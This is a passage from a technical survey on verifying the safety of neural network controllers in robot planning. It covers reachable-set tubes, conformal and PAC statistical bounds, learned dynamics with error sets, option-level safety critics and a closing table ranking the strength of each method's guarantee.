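Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER, running on a desktop computer with one GPU, with two older solvers, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. The older solvers encode the dynamics and the network together as an optimization problem with many yes-or-no variables, such as whether a given neuron is active. For the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly 3,941 and OVERTVerify 16,348. For a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, the times were 0.7, 562 and 984 seconds. CLIPPER could attempt all 12 test instances, but the older solvers could attempt only 4. Seven of the other eight have controllers with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent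 neurons, which the older solvers cannot handle. The eighth, an airplane with 12 state variables, has a ReLU controller but was too large for them.

Of these 12 requirements, eight hold, and CLIPPER proved six. No tool in the comparison could verify the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft, not even CORA, which had verified the quadrotor in the competition. The two results do not conflict, because Akinwande and colleagues tested discrete-time versions of the benchmarks.

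Splitting the start set can add little computation time when the parts are processed in parallel. In one test of Shen and Chou's tool DiffReach, splitting the set into eight parts raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds and reduced the volume of the result by 70%. For a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a method that applied CROWN to all time steps jointly, though its sets were slightly larger.

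With GPUs, computing time also depends less on the number of state variables. DiffReach took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 variables and 0.20 seconds for a group of six with 72. The six quadrotors were coupled as if by springs, and the computation covered 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones. Memory use still grows with the square of the number of variables.

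A high-dimensional system can still be hard to enclose tightly if its components strongly affect one another. For an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed ranges for the hand's position were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled ones. With 512 parts, the ratios fell to 1.5 and 1.4, and the computation still took under 0.4 seconds. Shen and Chou do not describe a neural controller in either the arm test or the test with six drones, so these times are not evidence that a learned policy for 40 or 72 variables is equally easy to verify. The drones' starting uncertainty was also small, with positions and velocities within 0.05 of their planned values, compared with 0.4 for the competition's quadrotor.

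Computations this fast can run while a robot is working. Shen and Chou had a robot arm push a T-shaped block to a target while a planner computed reachable sets for many candidate plans and replanned about ten times a second. These sets bound the state only at the planner's time steps, so they are not tubes. Still, the speed suggests that a planner with options may be able to compute some tubes after the robot starts moving.

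### Policies that use images

All these controllers receive a few numbers such as position and speed. A camera image gives a controller thousands of inputs, and no practical equation describes how each pixel changes as the robot moves. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging Dimensions* that image-based controllers may also have hundreds of layers with thousands of neurons, whereas the controllers that tube tools accept usually have a few layers with dozens. The competition's limit of five hidden layers shows that this gap remains.

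One approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates an image from the robot's state. The generator and the controller then form one large network whose inputs are the state and a few numbers that vary the image. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system of this kind, whose state consists only of the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and used 374 GPU-hours to analyze them, but left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752.

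Some of the arguments in CLIPPER's analysis of the braking system do not involve the network. Drag slows the car even if the controller never brakes, so a slow car far from the obstacle is safe whatever the network does. The image experiments took 120 GPU-hours in total on a data-centre GPU. The cruise-control network instead receives distance and speed as numbers. CLIPPER verified one start set for cruise control in half a second on a much weaker GPU, although that system has six state variables instead of two.

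Geng and colleagues object that such a proof is only as good as the image generator, because nobody can guarantee that its pictures match what the camera would see. Their own method keeps the real images but gives up certainty:

1. They record runs of the image-based controller in a test facility where extra sensors measure the true state.
2. They train several small networks to choose the same controls from the state alone, each for a different part of the start set. The training also discourages networks whose output changes sharply with the state, since these are harder to enclose.
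3. A conventional tool, POLAR, computes reachable sets for each small network.
4. They measure how far the runs of the small networks depart from those of the original controller, and widen the sets by a statistical bound on this distance.

The bound in the last step comes from *conformal prediction*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For each region of start states, Geng and colleagues draw 60 at random, run both controllers from each, and record the largest distance between the two runs at any time step. For a failure probability of 5%, the bound is the 58th smallest of these distances, since $\lceil 61 \times 0.95 \rceil = 58$. The distance for a 61st start state drawn the same way is within this bound with a probability of at least 95%. Two of the 60 recorded distances may exceed the bound.

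The tests covered a pendulum, a car climbing out of a valley, and a pole on a cart. Ten simulated runs from each cell of start states gave an estimate of which cells were safe. The method verified 79%, 72% and 75% of the safe cells, respectively. About 2% of the cells it declared safe for the car were unsafe, compared with almost none for the pendulum and the cart. A sound method would not declare any unsafe cell safe.

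Widening the set of controls at every step, instead of widening the final sets, verified only 41%, 27% and 72% of the safe cells. The pendulum figure fell to 6% when one small network was used for the whole start set, because the bound on the difference in controls was then too loose.

The guarantee is weaker than the theorem's wording suggests. According to the theorem, the widened sets contain every run of the image-based controller from the region with probability at least 95%. But conformal prediction covers one start state drawn at random, not the worst start state in the region. If 3% of the start states lead to runs outside the sets, the statistical bound can be correct even though the sets don't contain every run. The method also assumes that a state always produces the same image, which would be false if the lighting changed.

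The 95% applies to start states drawn from the same distribution as the 60 samples, which Geng and colleagues chose to be uniform. In a chain of options, each option after the first starts where the previous one ended, and those states may cluster where the small network imitates the original badly. Even if the distributions match, the permitted failure probabilities add up, reaching as much as 50% for ten options. The sets Geng and colleagues compute also cover only the time steps, so a planner would have to enclose the motion between steps separately.

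### What a complete abstract model would cost

A planner needs far more than one tube. Suppose a system has six state variables, the abstract model divides the range of each into ten parts, and ten options can start in every cell. The model then has $10^6$ cells and needs $10^7$ tubes. CORA took 33 seconds for the quadrotor. At that rate, computing all the tubes one after another would take about ten years. A server that could run 64 of these computations at once without slowing down would finish in two months.

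This illustration is not a forecast, because the time per tube varies enormously. Computing tubes for the small networks of Geng and colleagues took about half a second per cell of the pendulum's start set, and at that rate the ten million tubes would take 58 days. They would take more than 6,000 years at 5.8 hours each, the average for the race car's 90-degree right turns. Storage is a smaller problem, because a tube of 50 boxes takes 600 numbers, and ten million such tubes fit into 48 gigabytes.

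Adding a seventh state variable would multiply the work by ten, whereas an eleventh option would add only 10%. With the quadrotor's 12 variables, the same calculation gives ten million years of computing time. If symmetry makes two of the six variables unnecessary, such as map coordinates, the planner needs $10^5$ different tubes, which take 38 days at 33 seconds each.

The planner can also compute tubes *lazily*, only when its search needs them. A forward search suits this because it starts in the robot's current cell, picks an option, computes its tube, and continues only with the cells that the option's End touches. The backward search described earlier is a poor fit, because it has to know where each option ends before it can tell which cells lead to the target.

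How much this saves depends on the width of End. Suppose the planner checks a plan of three options. If each End overlaps two cells along each of the six variables, it touches $2^6 = 64$ cells, and the plan must assign an option to each. The check then needs at most $1 + 64 + 64^2 = 4{,}161$ tubes, or 38 hours at 33 seconds each. If each End overlaps three cells along each variable, it touches 729, and the maximum rises to 532,171 tubes and about 200 days. Neighbouring cells often lead to the same places, so the actual counts should be lower, but the planner may have to reject several plans before one passes.

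If the same option can follow from every state in an End, the planner can leave out the cells and start the next tube from the whole End. Three tubes are then enough, and they take 99 seconds at the same rate, but they are valid only for this plan.

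## Learned dynamics, random outcomes and tubes estimated from samples

A tube computation needs a model of how the system moves. When accurate equations aren't available, engineers can train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and the control. Tools such as DiffReach can then compute sets that enclose the states the network predicts, but the real system may visit states outside those sets. Shen and Chou acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the learned dynamics.

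The same limit applies to tests of how tight a tube is. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) computes tubes through a learned *world model*, which stands in for a system that a controller steers from images. It treats the hull of 4,096 runs of this model as the true tube. The comparison measures how far the computed tube extends beyond the model's own runs, but it cannot show that a real robot would stay inside the tube.

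### Adding a bound on the model's error

Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that the network predicts after one step from state $x$ with control $u$. To reach the real system, the proof needs a set $W$ that contains every possible prediction error, so that the real next state satisfies

$$x^+ \in f(x,u) + W.$$

The algorithm then adds $W$ to the computed set at the end of every step, as it would add wheel slip or any other disturbance. If $W$ contains every error, the sets contain the real state at every time step.

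A short calculation shows how far the real system can drift from the model. Suppose no prediction is off by more than $w$, and one step of the model under the policy multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*. Let $e_k$ be the largest possible distance between the real and the predicted state after $k$ steps from the same start. Each step stretches the old error by up to $L$ and adds a new one:

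$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + w, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Applying this $k$ times gives

$$e_k \le w\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = w\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

For $L = 1$ the sum is $kw$, and for $L < 1$ it never exceeds $w/(1-L)$.

The detour in the running example takes 30 steps. With $w = 0.005$, the bound after the last step is 0.05 if the policy corrects errors with $L = 0.9$, 0.15 if $L = 1$, and 0.82 if $L = 1.1$. The detour's End can expand by 0.4 units in each coordinate before it leaves the goal square, so the proof that the detour reaches the goal fails when $L = 1.1$. The tube still misses the obstacle, which is 0.9 units away.

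A planner can also apply this formula to a tube already computed from the model alone, by widening the set for step $k$ by $e_k$. This is usually looser than adding $W$ during the computation, because the formula applies the worst-case stretching $L$ at every step. In either case, if the network predicts the state every 0.2 seconds, the tube doesn't cover the motion between predictions. To cover it, the planner can widen the obstacles using a limit on the real robot's speed, or the network can be trained to predict the rate of change $\dot x$. If that prediction is off by at most $w$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$, the error after time $t$ is at most $w(e^{Lt}-1)/L$.

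Shen and Chou train dynamics models with a penalty on the width of the computed sets, which made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly worse. A narrower set does not show that the real system spreads less, since the network may have learned to understate the spread. With $W$ included, however, a less accurate model can give a better tube. Over 30 steps, the formula allows an error of 0.27 for $w = 0.004$ and $L = 1.05$, but only 0.18 for $w = 0.006$ and $L = 1$.

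### Where an error bound could come from

Training usually minimizes the average squared error, which can be small even if the error is large in some rarely visited state. Engineers can bound the largest error by combining measurements with a limit on how fast the error can change between them. For example, suppose each of the benchmark robot's four state variables and two controls ranges over 1 unit, and engineers measure the error at every combination of ten evenly spaced values of each. No point is then more than 0.05 from a measured one in any variable. If the largest measured error is 0.002 and the error changes by at most 0.1 per unit, the error cannot exceed $0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.007$ anywhere in the region.

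This argument requires a million noise-free measurements. It also depends on the limit of 0.1, which has to come from knowledge of the physics, because measurements alone can't rule out that the real system behaves differently between the measured points.

Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, the statistical method that Geng and colleagues used for image-based controllers. This method needs no such limit, but an error bound that holds in 99% of steps can fail at some step in up to 30% of 30-step runs. Engineers can avoid this by bounding the largest error in each run, which takes at least 99 recorded runs for a 99% guarantee. As with the image-based controllers, the guarantee covers only runs drawn the same way as the recorded ones, so it may not hold for a new option.

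Wherever the bound comes from, the robot can test it during execution by comparing each predicted state with the next measured state. An error outside $W$ shows that the tube no longer applies. The controller can then stop or switch to a backup, although the warning may come too late.

### Random dynamics

If the outcome of an action is random, a tube has to include every possible outcome, however unlikely. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of slipping 0.1 units towards the bottom of the map in each step of the detour. Ten slips in a row would put it inside the obstacle, so the tube touches the obstacle and the detour fails the check. But a collision requires at least nine slips in the first ten steps, which has a probability of about $10^{-17}$. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so it makes the tube cover the entire map.

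It is then more useful to ask how likely a violation is during the option, and a tube can still help answer this if the algorithm ignores only very rare noise. Suppose each step adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each coordinate. A single value exceeds 0.01, or five standard deviations, in magnitude with probability $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The detour draws 60 such values, so the chance that any of them does is at most 1 in 29,000. A tube for errors of up to 0.01 per step therefore contains the whole run with probability at least $1 - 1/29{,}000$, and its End, $[-0.4, 0.4]^2$, fits in the goal.

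This method is sound but loose. The tube allows for 30 errors of 0.01 in the same direction, a total of 0.3, while the sum of the actual errors has a standard deviation of only 0.011.

If each option has a violation probability of at most $p$ from every state where it may start, the probability of any violation over a plan of $n$ options is at most $np$. The hand-over condition must still hold, or a failed hand-over must count as a violation.

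### Learning the safety of an option

Probabilistic Option Shielding, the method of Ascari and colleagues, estimates the probability that a whole option runs safely. Write $p(s,a)$ for the probability that the single action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and $P(s,o)$ for the probability that option $o$ is safe from $s$ to its end. Then

$$P(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,p(s,a)\,\bigl(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(s',o)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

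where the average runs over the action $a$ that the option's policy chooses and the next state $s'$. If the option stops at $s'$, only the current action counts. If it continues, the rest of the run must be safe too. For example, suppose the first action is certainly safe and takes the agent to the option's end with probability 0.7. Otherwise the agent slides into a cell from which the rest of the option is only 50% safe. The option's safety is then $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$.

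Every state at a time step inside the option therefore counts, unlike in an endpoint model. If the option always ends within $N$ steps and the number of states is finite, applying the equation $N$ times gives the exact probability from any initial guess. Each application accounts for one more step of the option, and every run has ended after $N$ steps, so the guess no longer affects the result.

The exact calculation requires all transition probabilities. Ascari and colleagues instead train a *critic*, a table or network that estimates $P(s,o)$ from experience. After each observed transition, they calculate the expression inside the average, using the critic's current estimate of $P(s',o)$, and move the estimate of $P(s,o)$ towards the result. They then multiply the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

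The rescaling makes the agent less likely to choose dangerous options but does not exclude them. If the agent would otherwise choose equally between options that are 90% and 10% safe, it still picks the more dangerous one a tenth of the time. If both are 1% safe, the rescaling leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The experiments use two maps in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. Each of the four options takes the agent to the next intersection in one compass direction. Half the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger map, 43 cells on a side, also has a military zone that the agent must never enter. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of the new one, so it may fail to brake in time. Each method was trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

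On the large map, the option-level shield reduced violations by 87% relative to the same option learner without a safety mechanism, as mentioned earlier, and by 83% relative to a learner that treats safety as a limit on average cost. Those two learners were the only other methods that consistently reached the goal there. Pretraining the critic brought violations close to zero. On the small map, the agent also learned the task with a shield that checked only the next action, but the option-level shield had 75% fewer violations when its critic learned during training and 98% fewer when the critic was pretrained.

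In tuning runs on the large map, the cost-limit learner made about 770 violations, so an 83% cut would still leave roughly 130.

### Why a learned critic is not a bound

The convergence theorem applies to the exact equation, not to an estimate from a finite number of runs. If an option causes a collision once in a thousand runs, there is a 61% chance that 500 runs contain none, in which case nothing in the data would lower the critic's estimate. Errors also spread, because the estimate for one state is used to compute the estimates for the states before it. A neural critic adds further errors in states that appear rarely or never in its training data.

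One setting in Ascari and colleagues shows that good results do not require accurate probabilities. When the critic was a table learned during training on the small map, each update completely replaced the old estimate with the latest result. Because the agent's movements there are random, the estimate keeps changing with recent outcomes and never settles on the average. The one-step probabilities also have to be right. The experiments assume correct safety rules and noise-free sensors.

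Testing a learned tube on randomly drawn states can give it a probabilistic guarantee. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) does this for DeepReach, which trains a network to predict which states a system can stay safe from. The resulting tube is only as accurate as the network, so it needs a separate check. The method allows some violations among the samples, but the guarantee is then weaker.

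If 300 independent test runs of an option contain no violation, the violation probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. With one violation, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Showing that the probability is below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million runs without a violation. Like conformal bounds, these bounds apply only to start states drawn from the same distribution as in the test.

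### Bounding probabilities with interval models

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) study neural policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy gives every action some probability, so an ordinary tube would have to cover every sequence of actions. They instead compute an upper bound on the violation probability that holds for every start state.

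Their method groups states into polyhedra and bounds the probability of each action within each polyhedron. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose a car's policy brakes with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on where the car is in the polyhedron, and the car crashes if it does not brake. The worst-case crash probability is then 0.4. Splitting the polyhedron into parts with ranges of $[0.6, 0.7]$ and $[0.8, 0.9]$ lowers this bound to 0.2 for the second part.

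The method repeats such splits until the ranges are narrow enough. It uses random samples to help decide where to split, but computes the final ranges by optimizing over the whole polyhedron, so the bound remains sound. A model checker then finds the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps.

For a bouncing ball that an agent has to keep in motion for 20 steps, the bound was 0.63 with rectangular cells and 0 with octagonal ones, so the 0.63 was due entirely to the shape of the cells. For a cruise controller over seven steps, bounds ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, and the tightest took two and a half hours to compute. For an inverted pendulum over six steps, the bound was 0.057 and took more than an hour to compute.

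Bacci and Parker check the state at every time step but do not use options. Their method could bound the violation probability of an option if $k$ were the option's maximum duration and the model stopped each run when the option ends. The method needs a known model of the environment and does not cover the motion between steps. Its short horizons are also an obstacle, since the detour alone takes 30 steps.

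### Contracts for subtasks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) builds systems from options. Each option has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a minimum probability of reaching an exit state in time. In the high-level model, an option reaches its exit set with exactly this minimum probability and otherwise leads to a failure state. The paper proves that if every option meets its minimum from every entry state, the real system's probability of completing the task is at least the one computed from the model. As the hand-over condition, each option's exit set must lie entirely inside or entirely outside the entry set of any other option.

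The main example is a labyrinth in which an agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.95 without touching lava. If a route takes five options, a minimum success probability of 0.99 for each is enough, since $0.99^5 = 0.951$. An optimization can choose these minimums automatically and revise them when an option is hard to learn. The agent can also reuse trained options in new tasks, and in one case the model correctly predicted success in a new environment before the agent had taken a step there.

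The model records only whether an option succeeds or fails. It accounts for lava inside a room because touching lava ends the task, so a run that touches lava never counts as a success. If the agent could cross the lava and reach the exit, that run would still count as a success under the contract. An engineer can prevent this by making every unsafe state end the option in failure. A success probability of at least 0.95 then limits the probability of a violation to 5%, although some of those failures may be harmless timeouts.

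Neary and colleagues estimate the success probabilities from test runs, which does not prove their theorem's premise. One failure in 100 runs gives an estimate of 0.99, but at 95% confidence the true probability could be as low as 0.953. Five options in a row with that probability would all succeed only 79% of the time.

### PAC guarantees for rooms

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) attach confidence levels to such estimates in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. The environment is a map of rooms, with a separate policy for each direction in which the agent may leave a room. Each policy must reach its exit without visiting a bad state, so the requirement explicitly covers the state at every time step of the option.

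While learning these policies, their method also learns a small, finite model of the rooms. The planner uses this model to choose the exits. The *transition loss* measures how much the model's transition probabilities differ from the real ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 15,000 suitable transitions sampled in simulation are enough to give a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound on this loss with 95% confidence and an allowance of 0.01 for sampling error.

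The loss then limits the error in the model's prediction of the *value*, which is the probability of success with later successes counting for less. If $\ell$ is the loss, $T$ the average episode length and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the predicted and the real value differ by at most

$$\frac{\ell\,T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of 100 steps, a useful limit of 0.1 would require a loss below 0.00001. The reported loss bounds lie between 0.32 and 0.78. Even with $T = 1$, the smallest of these gives a limit of 32 for a value that cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is correct but uninformative for these policies.

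Part of the problem is that the loss is estimated as 1 minus the average probability the model gave to the transitions that occurred. A perfect model of a fair coin toss would give each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimated loss would be 0.5 although the true loss is 0.

Direct comparisons were better in some tests than in others. The table gives results for a grid world and for the video game Doom, in which the agent sees images:

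| Environment | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Doom, 8 opponents | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 opponents | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The Doom predictions are close, but one grid prediction is more than 40 times too high. Discounting also makes the value a poor measure of safety. With eight Doom opponents, a value of 0.234 would prove only that at most 77% of runs fail, whereas the observed failure rate was 11%.

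Delgrange and colleagues also prove that the guarantees for single rooms extend to the whole map. A policy may have been trained from random positions in a room, while the planner always sends the agent in through a door. The theorem therefore requires that training covered every state the combined controller visits, and it adds a loss for errors in predicting where the agent enters. They prove that another constant in the theorem exists but do not give its size.

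### Tubes from simulated runs

Samples can also produce a tube directly. GoTube simulates runs from many points in a ball of start states and encloses the results. Each run covers only one start state, but as *TubeDAgger* (2025) explains, Lipschitz continuity extends the result to its neighbours. Suppose a simulated run ends 0.25 units from the run that began at the centre, and the distance between two runs can at most triple by then. Every run that starts within 0.01 units of the simulated one then ends within $0.25 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.28$ units of the central run.

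*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube's tube as conservative up to a user-chosen confidence level and tightness factor. Over-approximation errors do not accumulate from one time step to the next, so there is no wrapping effect. Runs at lower confidence take less time, so the developers start with one and repeat it at higher confidence only if it verifies the property. *TubeDAgger* uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert policy visits, which helps reduce how often the expert must intervene while another policy learns.

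A confidence of 95% allows a 5% chance that the sampling produced a tube that is too small, which is different from 5% of runs leaving the tube. A tube that is too small stays wrong each time the planner uses it. In a library of 10,000 tubes, up to 500 could be wrong on average. For 99% confidence that all of them are right, each needs an error probability of at most one in a million. The guarantee also depends on valid Lipschitz constants and an accurate simulator, so a learned simulator would again need an error bound.

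### Volumes swept in demonstrations

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rely on human demonstrations instead. Their robot planner, described in *Decompose and Reorganize*, combines planned movements with camera-based policies that imitate people, for tasks such as wiping a cup with two robot arms. They consider it intractable to check these policies by simulating them forward, because the policies act randomly.

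For each skill, they replay the demonstrations in simulation and divide the workspace into small cubes. They record which cubes the arms or the handled objects occupy at each time, then store for every cube $v$ the smallest distance to any occupied cube:

$$\mathrm{MDF}(v) = \min_{t}\ \min_{u \in O_t} \lVert u - v\rVert,$$

where $O_t$ is the set of occupied cubes at time $t$. The planner rejects the skill if an obstacle lies within 3 centimetres of the swept volume. It can then move the obstacle first, as it did with a toy plunger in the middle of the table.

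This test covers the whole movement, but it describes the demonstrations rather than the policy. Chen and colleagues note that it may be inaccurate when the policy drifts. It can also be too strict, since 17 of 57 rejected obstacle positions would not have caused a collision. That figure does not cover collisions at obstacle positions that the test accepted.

Some skills had as few as 20 demonstrations. Even if the policy imitated the person perfectly, a new run would have up to a 1 in 21 chance of reaching higher than all 20, and the same applies to each other direction. The 3-centimetre margin absorbs small differences, but no calculation shows that it is large enough.

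### Ranking the guarantees

The table ranks the methods by how strong their guarantee is when its assumptions hold.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | States inside the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube with an error set $W$ | No run violates safety | $W$ contains every error and disturbance | All |
| Tube that ignores rare noise | Upper bound on the violation probability from every start state | Known noise distribution | All |
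| Interval Markov model | Upper bound on the violation probability from every start state | Known environment model | All at time steps |
| GoTube | Tube contains all runs, with chosen confidence | Accurate simulator, valid Lipschitz constants | All simulated times |
| Subtask contracts | Lower bound on the probability of success | True minimum for every option and entry state | Only if unsafe states cause failure |
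| PAC composition | Limit on the error in the predicted value, with chosen confidence | Training covers all states visited later | All at time steps |
| Option-safety critic | None | Correct one-step probabilities, enough experience | All at time steps |
| Swept volumes | None | Policy stays close to the demonstrations | Those in the demonstrations |

A tube computed through a learned model without an error set would rank near the bottom, because its guarantee applies only to the model and not to the real system. The critic ranks above swept volumes because it learns from runs of the option itself. More demonstrations would give a more accurate picture of the demonstrator's behavior, but not of the policy's.

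Methods without a guarantee can still save work. A planner can use a critic to decide which options to try first, then accept only those whose tubes pass the safety check. A wrong estimate from the critic may waste computing time or cause the planner to miss a good plan, but it cannot make the planner accept an option that fails the check.
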